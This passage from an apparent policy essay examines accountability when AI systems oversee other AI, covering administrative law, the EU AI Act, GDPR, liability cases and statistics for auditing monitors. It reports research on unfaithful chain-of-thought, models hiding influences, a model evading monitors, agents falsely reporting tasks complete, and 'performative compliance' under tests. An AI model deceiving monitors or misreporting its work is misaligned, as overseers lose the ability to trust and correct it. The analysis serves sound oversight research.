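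The US government has already begun to use AI for this sort of work. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Officials apparently expect AI to do "80% to 90%" of the work of writing rules, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department can still invite comments on a draft that AI wrote, but it is harder to see how it would give its true reasons for the rule. If a model writes the justification and an official signs it without thinking it through, nobody adopted the rule for the published reasons.

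### Three decisions an AI company might delegate

Caputo applies these ideas to three decisions. The first is when a company must carry out a full evaluation of a model's risks. An AI system would study what the model can do and how it might cause harm in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, then propose a threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject. This threshold determines when to look for danger, so it is easier to delegate than a critical risk threshold, which determines how much danger is acceptable and which Caputo thinks needs close human involvement. But if the evaluation threshold is set too high, nobody may find out that a model has passed the critical one.

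The second decision is how to divide up red-teaming effort. The AI system would decide where to look and explain its choices, and a person would approve only very large shifts in effort. AI already does some of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote prompts designed to make earlier models give dangerous help. OpenAI then tried those prompts on the new model.

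However, small shifts can add up to a large one. If a person must approve any change of more than 10 percentage points, an AI system could still move 3 points a month from biology to cybersecurity, or 36 points in a year, without approval. The company should therefore measure each change against the last allocation that a person approved.

The third decision is how much computing power each user gets. Software already makes this decision for each ChatGPT request. Caputo worries that access to computing power might one day become essential to ordinary life. Agencies must follow procedural rules when they distribute essential benefits, and users might need similar rights enforceable against an AI company or a government. People would then decide what users are entitled to, and the AI system would apply those rules to each request.

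### Officials can be dismissed, questioned and prosecuted

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of AI governance's problems. One difference is that a court or legislative committee can question an official under oath, and a prosecutor can charge one who lies, while an AI system can answer questions but faces no penalty for answering falsely. If responsibility does not transfer to an AI overseer, as argued earlier, a person has to vouch for its account and face the penalty if they knew it was false.

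Dismissal is more complicated. Caputo describes agencies as fairly independent, and the paper cites a 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being dismissed without cause. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in June 2026, reasoning that anyone who wields executive power must answer to the President and so must be removable by the President. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

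Replacing an AI overseer is even easier than dismissing a commissioner, so the overseer is easier to correct but has no independence. If the insurer's checker began to flag twice as many refusals, the directors could replace it with a more lenient one without telling anyone why. Job protection let commissioners make decisions that a President disliked. A checker might need similar protection, such as a rule that the directors cannot change it unless someone outside the claims business agrees.

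### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The duty to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Caputo suggested in 2025 that monitoring the chain of thought, along with other ways of examining a model, might guarantee legitimacy more completely than human agencies do, but most of the evidence since then is less encouraging.

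In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the model's reasoning and its answer to the user for words related to the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
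| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of cases, the answer contained no sign of the hint. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for the most open model and 94.7% for the least open. Models were fairly open about following a professor, but when the hint involved improperly obtained information, it appeared only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

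These figures are rough, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and a model may sometimes have chosen the wrong answer without being influenced, which would leave it with no influence to disclose. Still, the gap between reasoning and answers is large, and a regulator or customer would usually see only the answer.

AI judges have a similar problem. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers attached labels to texts that AI judges were comparing. The judges consistently preferred texts labelled new to those labelled old, and their explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that some open-weight models occasionally acknowledged such cues. Closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were less transparent about them and at least as biased. An agency that made decisions this way would break the rule against made-up reasons.

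*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) tests a remedy that resembles deciding on the record. The judge must fix the evidence it will rely on, then score the texts, and only then rank them. A similar rule could require a claims agent to list the facts in the plumber's report before it classifies the damage.

There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked other AI models to make such predictions for 18 models, with and without the explanations, and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

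(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they deliver 30% of the possible improvement. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about the model that outsiders lack.

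But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who had approved GPT-5.2 as a decision-maker because they agreed with that principle would have been relying on a principle it did not follow.

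Newer models may be harder to check in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the system that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, part of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

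*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about whether a model's written reasoning can be used to monitor it. A model may produce a rationale after reaching its answer, write text that helps it compute without describing the computation, or encode hidden information in its choice of words. No single test detects all three, and none of the developers reports a full set of tests.

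### What people can do with a machine that they can't do with an official

Officials give false reasons too, and may not know their true ones. A judge cannot rerun an official's decision to find out, but the insurer could give its AI claims agent the same burst pipe claim a thousand times, remove the word "corrosion" from the plumber's report, and see how many refusals became payments. It could also change the customer's postcode or age. Caputo notes that faults in an algorithm are often easier to find and correct than faults in a person.

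This reply is strong because it doesn't depend on whether the model's explanation is true. Testers can learn what influences a decision by changing the facts one at a time. Administrative law could then require access to the model for testing instead of true reasons, so that a customer who suspects that one word in a report decided the case could have someone check.

The reply has limits, though. Somebody outside the insurer must be able to run the tests and think of the right facts to change. The system must also behave in tests as it does in use, which is uncertain for models that can recognise a test. Finding the cause of a refusal also does not justify it, so a person at the insurer will have to give the justification.

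### Would people have grounds to object to a correct rule?

Even if an AI system passed all these tests and wrote better rules than any regulator, people might still object that nobody had given it the right to make rules for them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes alignment, which means that a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which means that the people subject to its power widely believe this power is exercised rightfully. Abiri's example is social media, which let far more people publish and organise but left many of them asking why a few companies should set the rules for public speech. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may make those decisions fairer, but it cannot explain why Meta should have the power to make them.

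Abiri proposes three principles for making AI's authority more acceptable. Institutions that people already recognise should set the important rules, the reasons should come in a familiar form, and anyone affected should be able to get an impartial review. An earlier essay, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), explores public involvement in writing the principles that govern AI systems, as well as special AI courts.

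Abiri's definition is about what people believe, so we can use it to predict whether they will accept a rule, but not to judge whether they should. People sometimes accept bad rules, especially when a company presents them well. Whether people have grounds to object to a rule depends partly on what it means to call the rule correct.

Some questions have factual answers. If the rule states which moisture reading indicates a slow leak, and the AI system has found the most accurate threshold, a customer has little reason to object. Other questions involve a choice between people's interests. Checking every refusal twice would protect customers with valid claims but raise everyone's premiums, and data can't determine how much protection is worth paying for. The people who will bear the costs have a good case for having a say, even if the AI system would make the same choice they would.

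People live under many rules that unelected specialists wrote, such as technical standards for wiring. They can reasonably accept these rules because an elected body authorised them and can change them. If a regulator adopted an AI system's draft after real consultation, and could repeal it, the fact that a machine wrote it would be a weak objection. The objection is much stronger if the rule takes effect without anyone's approval, because people who dislike it then have nobody to persuade or vote out. Letting people object is also useful in practice, because nobody knows for certain in advance that a rule is correct, and complaints are one of the main ways to find out that it isn't.

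### Five decisions about insurance

Caputo does not offer a formal test for delegation, but the comparison with agencies suggests asking how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, how easily a person could check the decision, and whether the people affected should have a say. The table applies these questions to the insurance example.

| Decision | Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Public consent needed? | Who should decide |
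|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a small claim that appears valid | Low | Mostly, and the insurer bears the loss | Yes, by sampling | No | AI |
| Choose which refusals a person re-examines | Medium | Yes, if the insurer reviews the choice often | Fairly, by comparison with a random sample | No | AI, within set limits |
| Refuse a household claim | High for the customer | Only partly | Often not, if the facts are in dispute | No, but the customer is owed reasons | A person, with AI's help |
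| Make an exception for a sick customer just outside the rules | High for the customer | Only partly | No, because it is a matter of judgment | No | A person |
| Set the share of valid claims that insurers may wrongly refuse | High for millions of people | Slowly | Only after years of data | Yes | A regulator answerable to elected politicians |

The first two decisions are good candidates for delegation, provided that people also re-examine some refusals chosen at random.

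It is harder to say whether people or AI should decide to refuse a claim. An insurer that wrongly refuses one can pay later, but by then the customer may have spent a winter in a damp house, so it is much more useful for an assessor to check the refusal before it goes out than after an appeal. The assessor should also form a view before seeing the AI system's, as suggested earlier for the claims manager. If trials then showed that the AI system alone refused fewer valid claims than assessors did, and customers could quickly get a person to reconsider, there would be a good case for letting it decide.

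The public should make the last decision in the table, through officials it can remove from office, even if AI systems become more accurate. An AI system might predict more precisely than any official how many people a 1% limit would leave without money they were owed, and how much a stricter limit would add to premiums, but choosing between the limits depends on which outcome the public prefers.

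## What does the law require when AI oversees AI?

The EU's AI Act requires people to keep part of the work of overseeing *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The companies behind these systems have extra duties, including making human oversight possible. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority. In the insurance example, the software company is the provider of both the claims agent and the checker, and the insurer is the deployer.

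### The people the AI Act requires

Article 14 mainly addresses providers. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires them to design each high-risk system so that "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person does not have to approve every output.

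The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

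The authority and training that Article 26 requires correspond roughly to causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But the article sets no limit on how many cases a deployer may give one person. A regulator could argue that the "support" it requires includes enough time, though a deployer could argue that it means a help desk.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, who have analysed this part of the Act, doubt that awareness is enough and object that the duty falls mainly on providers, although working conditions also contribute to the bias. A provider can show a warning, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer has 96 seconds or ten minutes for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to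 draw on research into how people work with AI, and to make both providers and deployers responsible for addressing the bias.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink has a different worry, that the human overseer will become a "liability sponge" who bears the legal consequences of failures they could not realistically have prevented. This is the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone. The Act offers some protection, because its fines are aimed at businesses such as providers and deployers, not at the employee who does the overseeing. But a deployer can still meet its legal duty to appoint a trained overseer with authority, present the appointment as proof that it did its part, and then unfairly discipline that person when something goes wrong.

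The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and a second AI model cannot count as one of them.

As with two AI monitors, the second person helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they see the same blurred image and the same confidence score. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, both confirm 9% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 19.5% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5.

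The rule also has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats requiring two people as disproportionate. Yet police who act on a false match can arrest an innocent person, as happened in Detroit.

### When do these duties begin?

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometrics, employment, and pricing life and health insurance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

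Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a software company lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2030 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

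The delay affects what regulators can enforce, but an employer that uses AI to screen applicants today still has a moral duty to treat them fairly. If nobody at the company can overrule the system, the employer cannot excuse this to a rejected applicant by saying that the law starts next year.

### Can an AI overseer satisfy Article 14?

Suppose the insurer also sells health insurance. One AI system, the *pricer*, sets each applicant's premium, and another, the *price checker*, looks for mistakes. The price checker cannot satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. But it can support them, since the provider may build oversight measures into the system, and software might detect an odd premium sooner than a tired employee would.

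It is less clear whether Article 14 allows the insurer to have a person review only the premiums that the price checker flags. Overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and the employee can't override a premium without knowing about it. The insurer might reply that the employee can open any unflagged case, and that Article 14 requires only proportionate oversight. This reply seems weak unless the employee regularly opens some unflagged cases and knows what the price checker tends to miss.

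The price checker may itself be regulated too. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes AI agents that work together through linked actions. The rule is meant to stop providers from avoiding regulation by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. It would also make someone responsible for assessing how the parts work together, which nobody did in the burst pipe case. Adding a human reviewer would not exempt a system either, because the classification depends on what the system is for.

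The Act exempts some AI systems that check people's work by comparing their completed decisions with earlier ones, such as software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. Under the draft guidelines, the person must finish the assessment before the software checks it, and the software may only point out and explain discrepancies. Someone must then properly review the case before changing anything. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters whose decisions it checks.

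If an AI system took over the grading, the same software would have no completed human assessment to check, so it would probably lose the exemption. This difference is reasonable because the teacher has at least read the essay. However, the provider is the first to judge whether its own product qualifies. It must document its reasons, and the authorities can ask to see them.

Some AI overseers would be high-risk even when not combined with another high-risk system. The draft guidelines count an AI system as a safety component if it supervises another that performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The July amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude, for example, systems that only improve performance or convenience. An overseer for an emergency shutdown system would probably still qualify, since its purpose is to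 prevent physical harm. An overseer that only looked for intruders on the computer network would not qualify, because the Act treats cybersecurity separately.

AI agents fit the Act rather awkwardly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define an agent, although agents clearly meet its definition of an AI system. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. It also argues that the Act relies on companies passing information along a supply chain, and that agents widen existing gaps in that information. A deployer that knows little about how an agent behaves will struggle to train someone to oversee it.

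### Is an AI overseer's flag a decision?

These rules may not help the customer with the burst pipe, because the Act's high-risk list for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, and the law firm William Fry reads the draft guidelines as excluding systems used solely for claims management. The insurer would still have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendment weakened this duty. Under the text now in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

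The customer would have a better case under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance when a company needs automation to perform a contract or the person has explicitly agreed. In both of these cases, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the decision. The refusal fits Article 22 well because it denied the customer money that the policy promised, and no person took part.

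The insurer might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a related argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.

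The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have been unable to get an explanation from either company, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say that it had made no decision.

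An AI overseer's flag can work the same way. Suppose the software company runs a fraud checker for many insurers, and the insurers reject nearly every claim it flags. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the flag could count as the decision, even if an employee at the insurer signed the rejection letter. The software company might then owe the customer a human review. But if it only processes data on the insurer's instructions, the duty would more likely stay with the insurer.

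The Court gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff who reject 98% of flagged claims may be approving the flags without thinking, or the flags may nearly always be right. Adding some deliberately wrong flags would help a court or regulator tell the difference.

It is harder to say whether a missing flag counts as an automated decision. In the burst pipe case, the claims agent had already made an automated decision, so the customer would not need to prove that the checker made one too. But if a manager signed every refusal that the checker left unflagged, the insurer could say that a person decided, and the customer would have to argue that the manager drew strongly on the missing flag. *SCHUFA* did not deal with missing flags, but its reasoning seems to apply, because otherwise a company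 could escape Article 22 by having its software flag the exceptions instead of the refusals.

People can also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data, in terms the person can understand. The company may be able to do this by saying how far different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a complicated formula. The insurer could therefore rerun the burst pipe claim without the word "corrosion" and tell the customer the result. Under the GDPR, the customer can get an explanation and a second look whether or not anyone was morally at fault.

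### Can a company blame its own AI?

Companies have had little success in arguing that their AI is responsible for what it does. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. The airline's real policy, on another page of the website, did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

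In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

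The ruling came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also depended on a finding that Air Canada had been careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would make it harder for an insurer to blame its checker. Air Canada also said that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website, and the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the website against another. A customer has even less reason to know that an insurer's two AI systems might both be wrong.

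Later cases have extended the argument to companies that supply AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The judge treated the company, not the software, as the agent, and did not decide whether it had discriminated. If courts accept this theory more widely, a company whose customers let its AI overseer make their decisions could be liable to people it has never dealt with.

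The regional court in Hamburg, Germany, reached a similar result in September 2025. It ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from repeating a false claim about how a campaign group was funded. The court treated the chatbot's statement as the company's own.

California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took care, that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it. The careful insurer could therefore still win a negligence case in California, even if it had a moral duty to answer to the customer.

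In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply separate EU rules on defective products, which treat software as a product and can make its manufacturer liable for injuries without proof of fault. A customer who fell ill in a damp house might try to sue the software company under these rules, but would have to prove that the checker was defective and that the defect caused the illness. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, such as the unpaid claim.

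### What must AI developers disclose?

Two American state laws regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

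The framework has to cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This applies to automated oversight because developers use AI to monitor the AI agents they run internally. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these internal risks to the state. However, the law does not specifically require a developer to disclose how much of its oversight is done by AI. A developer could describe "continuous monitoring" in its framework without making clear whether any person reads the results.

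Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Because the time limit starts at discovery, the developer does not have to report anything if a model deceives an AI monitor and nobody else notices.

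New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments then brought it closer to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Both laws make developers answer to the state for what they say and do. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the published framework. New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives victims a new right to compensation. In Bovens's terms, the laws create a forum that can impose consequences, but it can judge a company only by what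 the company reports or an investigator finds. A developer that fully followed a weak framework might break neither law and still be to blame for the framework's weakness.

### Could an AI system have legal duties?

All these laws place duties on people and companies. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the law also place duties on AI agents themselves. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that obey their principals even when ordered to break the law, and want developers to build agents that refuse such orders. An agent would be a legal actor but not a legal person, with duties but no rights of its own. The insurer's claims agent, for instance, would have a legal duty not to take part in fraud, even if a director told it to.

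*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes a proposal that combines rules that apply before an agent is released with penalties for unlawful acts afterwards. In the riskiest uses, especially in government, an agent might need a certificate showing that it follows the law.

The idea has a parallel in English maritime law, where a claimant can bring a case against a ship without anyone treating the ship as a person. Hernandez Delgado finds closer models in Spanish entities without legal personality, such as investment funds, and in British authorised unit trusts. These arrangements keep their assets separate and need a regulator's approval, and courts or regulators can take action against them. An AI agent could similarly have its own fund, from which courts would take fines and damages, and a regulator could withdraw its licence to operate.

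A legal duty of this kind would not make an AI agent a moral agent. A ship can be the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Passing a law cannot give a machine the ability to understand why refusing a valid claim is wrong. So the argument that moral responsibility stays with people is compatible with giving AI agents legal duties.

An agent might also fail to keep its duties in practice. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens. An agent could also follow the exact words of a law while defeating its purpose. An agent trained to respect the purpose would have to make value judgments, which is part of what the proposal was meant to avoid. If agents only appear to follow the law, Hernandez Delgado argues, the framework could become a "liability tool" that rewards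 the appearance of lawful behaviour.

That would suit a company that wanted to protect itself. One feature Hernandez Delgado looks for in the Spanish and British models is that the people connected with the entity are not automatically liable for what it does. If this applied to AI agents, a software company could put €1 million into a checker's fund and sell the checker to every insurer in the country. If the checker then caused €5 million of losses, the fund would pay a fifth of them. The company could argue that the legally responsible party had paid all it could, which is similar to the argument Air Canada made and lost.

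O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose this. They want liability to reach the people who direct an agent as well as the agent itself, and they suggest duties for those people, such as not using an agent they know does not follow the law. A legislature that adopted the idea could make the fund an additional source of compensation, so that the software company and the insurer would still owe whatever the fund could not pay. It could also require the fund to be large enough to cover the harm the checker might do, but the company would then have little financial reason to want one.

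## Which institutions can keep people answerable for automated oversight?

Most legal duties for AI oversight fall on companies. An insurer can pay a fine out of its profits without anyone asking the people who chose the flag-only arrangement to explain it. To hold those people answerable, somebody has to know who they are and what they decided, and be able to make them respond.

### A named senior manager

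Britain faced this problem after the financial crisis of 2008. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018. A firm must get a regulator's approval for each of its most senior managers and file a statement of what each one is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine the manager only by showing that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

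In the burst pipe case, everyone involved could assume that somebody else had verified the classification. If the claims director's statement covers automated checking, the director is responsible for finding out whether anyone verifies it.

The insurer bought its checker from an outside company, but that does little to reduce the director's responsibility. Under UK outsourcing rules, a financial firm that hands an important function to a supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its own regulatory obligations. The firm must also secure the right to audit the supplier.

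One enforcement case comes close to automated oversight. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, and that TSB had relied on the supplier's assurances of readiness without enough evidence. A claims director who accepts a software company's word that its checker catches wrongful refusals is taking a similar risk.

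Such fines are rare, however. This one came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the bank's own fine. The best-known earlier fine under the regime, against the chief executive of Barclays in 2018, was for trying to identify a whistleblower, not for poor supervision. The small number of fines makes the deterrent effect hard to measure, but it doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because enforcement figures don't count the managers who test a supplier's claims to avoid a fine.

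Naming a person can also create a moral crumple zone higher up in the company, where a director takes the blame for failures they had little control over. To avoid this, the director needs the power to switch the checker off and enough staff to find out what it misses. If the finance director refuses to pay for those staff, a good statement of responsibilities would make clear that the finance director should answer for the refusal.

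### Rules set before the agent acts

The claims director cannot read every settlement, so most of the director's influence comes from the instructions the AI agent receives before it starts. Baum and colleagues call a full set of such instructions a *normative agenda*. It contains four kinds of material, shown in the table for the insurer's claims agent.

| Part of the agenda | What it settles | Example |
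|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first | Pay valid claims quickly, but put accuracy before speed |
| Limits | What the agent may and may not do | It may pay up to £5,000, but may not send a refusal |
| Considerations | What should count when the rules don't decide the case | A customer without heating or water needs an early answer |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand the case to a person | The plumber's report mentions more than one possible cause |

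The last row alone would probably have sent the burst pipe claim to an assessor. But nobody can think of every trigger in advance, so Baum and colleagues want the principal to inspect what the agent has done, revise the agenda and repeat the process. Some inspections would happen at the end of a day's work and others at longer intervals, with people affected by the agent's decisions taking part.

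Inspection matters because an agent can do harm through many small decisions that each look reasonable. In one example, an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, with a sensible reason each time. After half a dozen messages, the confidential work has spread further than the researcher would have allowed. She may never have written down how strictly she wanted to keep it confidential, and may not realise how strictly until she sees the pattern. Similarly, an insurer might find that most of the slow-leak claims its agent refuses come from people in older houses. It would then have to decide whether old pipes explain the pattern or whether the agent treats any mention of age as a reason to refuse.

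For this to work, the agenda must express reasons as well as rules, people must be able to compare the agent's record with it, and revisions must reach the agent before the next inspection. A million correct written justifications would not be enough if no person could read them. Baum and colleagues suspect that present agents do not meet these demands. They cite the *Agents of Chaos* study, in which some agents reported that a task was complete when it was not, so an inspector who read only their reports would have been misled. They conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight but cannot support it.

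The process can also turn into a ritual, which Baum and colleagues call "oversight theatre". A committee meets every quarter, looks at a summary, signs the minutes and changes nothing. They admit that their account cannot prevent this, but the principal would still have to answer for any harm, because on their view answerability does not depend on fault. A regulator could look at how the agenda has changed. Unless the first draft was exceptionally good, an agenda that has not changed after two years of inspections suggests that the committee was not really inspecting anything.

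### How much can an audit find?

Even a serious inspection may find nothing, because the worst faults are often rare. Take the company from the earlier example, whose agents took 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 were violations. Its monitor caught 90 of them, which left 10 among 989,911 unflagged actions. If an auditor checks 1,000 of the unflagged actions at random, the expected number of violations in the sample is

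1,000 × 10 ÷ 989,911 ≈ 0.01.

The auditor therefore has about a 99% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 256,000 actions, which would take more than 8,500 hours at two minutes each.

If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen unflagged actions and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate among unflagged actions is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a proportion *p* of the unflagged actions were violations, the chance of finding none in *n* checks would be about (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

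For 1,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 of 989,911. The auditor would expect this result if the monitor had missed 10 violations, but could also get it if the monitor had missed 1,000.

The company can learn more about its monitor by planting violations, since it then knows where they are. If it plants 300 and the monitor catches them all, the rule of three puts the monitor's miss rate for violations of that kind below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the monitor had missed one, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

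The result applies only to the kinds of violation that were planted. Suppose 80 of the 100 real violations resemble the planted ones, and the other 20 belong to a type that nobody thought to plant. A monitor that never detects the second type could catch every planted violation and still miss a fifth of the real ones. People plant the faults they can imagine. An AI system asked to invent faults may leave out the ones that similar models overlook, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Invented cases may also look artificial, and a monitor or reviewer that recognises a test may check it more carefully.

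An insurer can make its tests more realistic by copying mistakes found in other ways, such as through complaints. It could take the burst pipe claim, change the names and the room, and plant a hundred versions. Random checks are also useful when mistakes are fairly common. If 1% of the insurer's unflagged refusals are wrong, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. They are much less useful for finding something that happens ten times in a million, such as an agent tampering with its own monitor.

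### Oversight in layers

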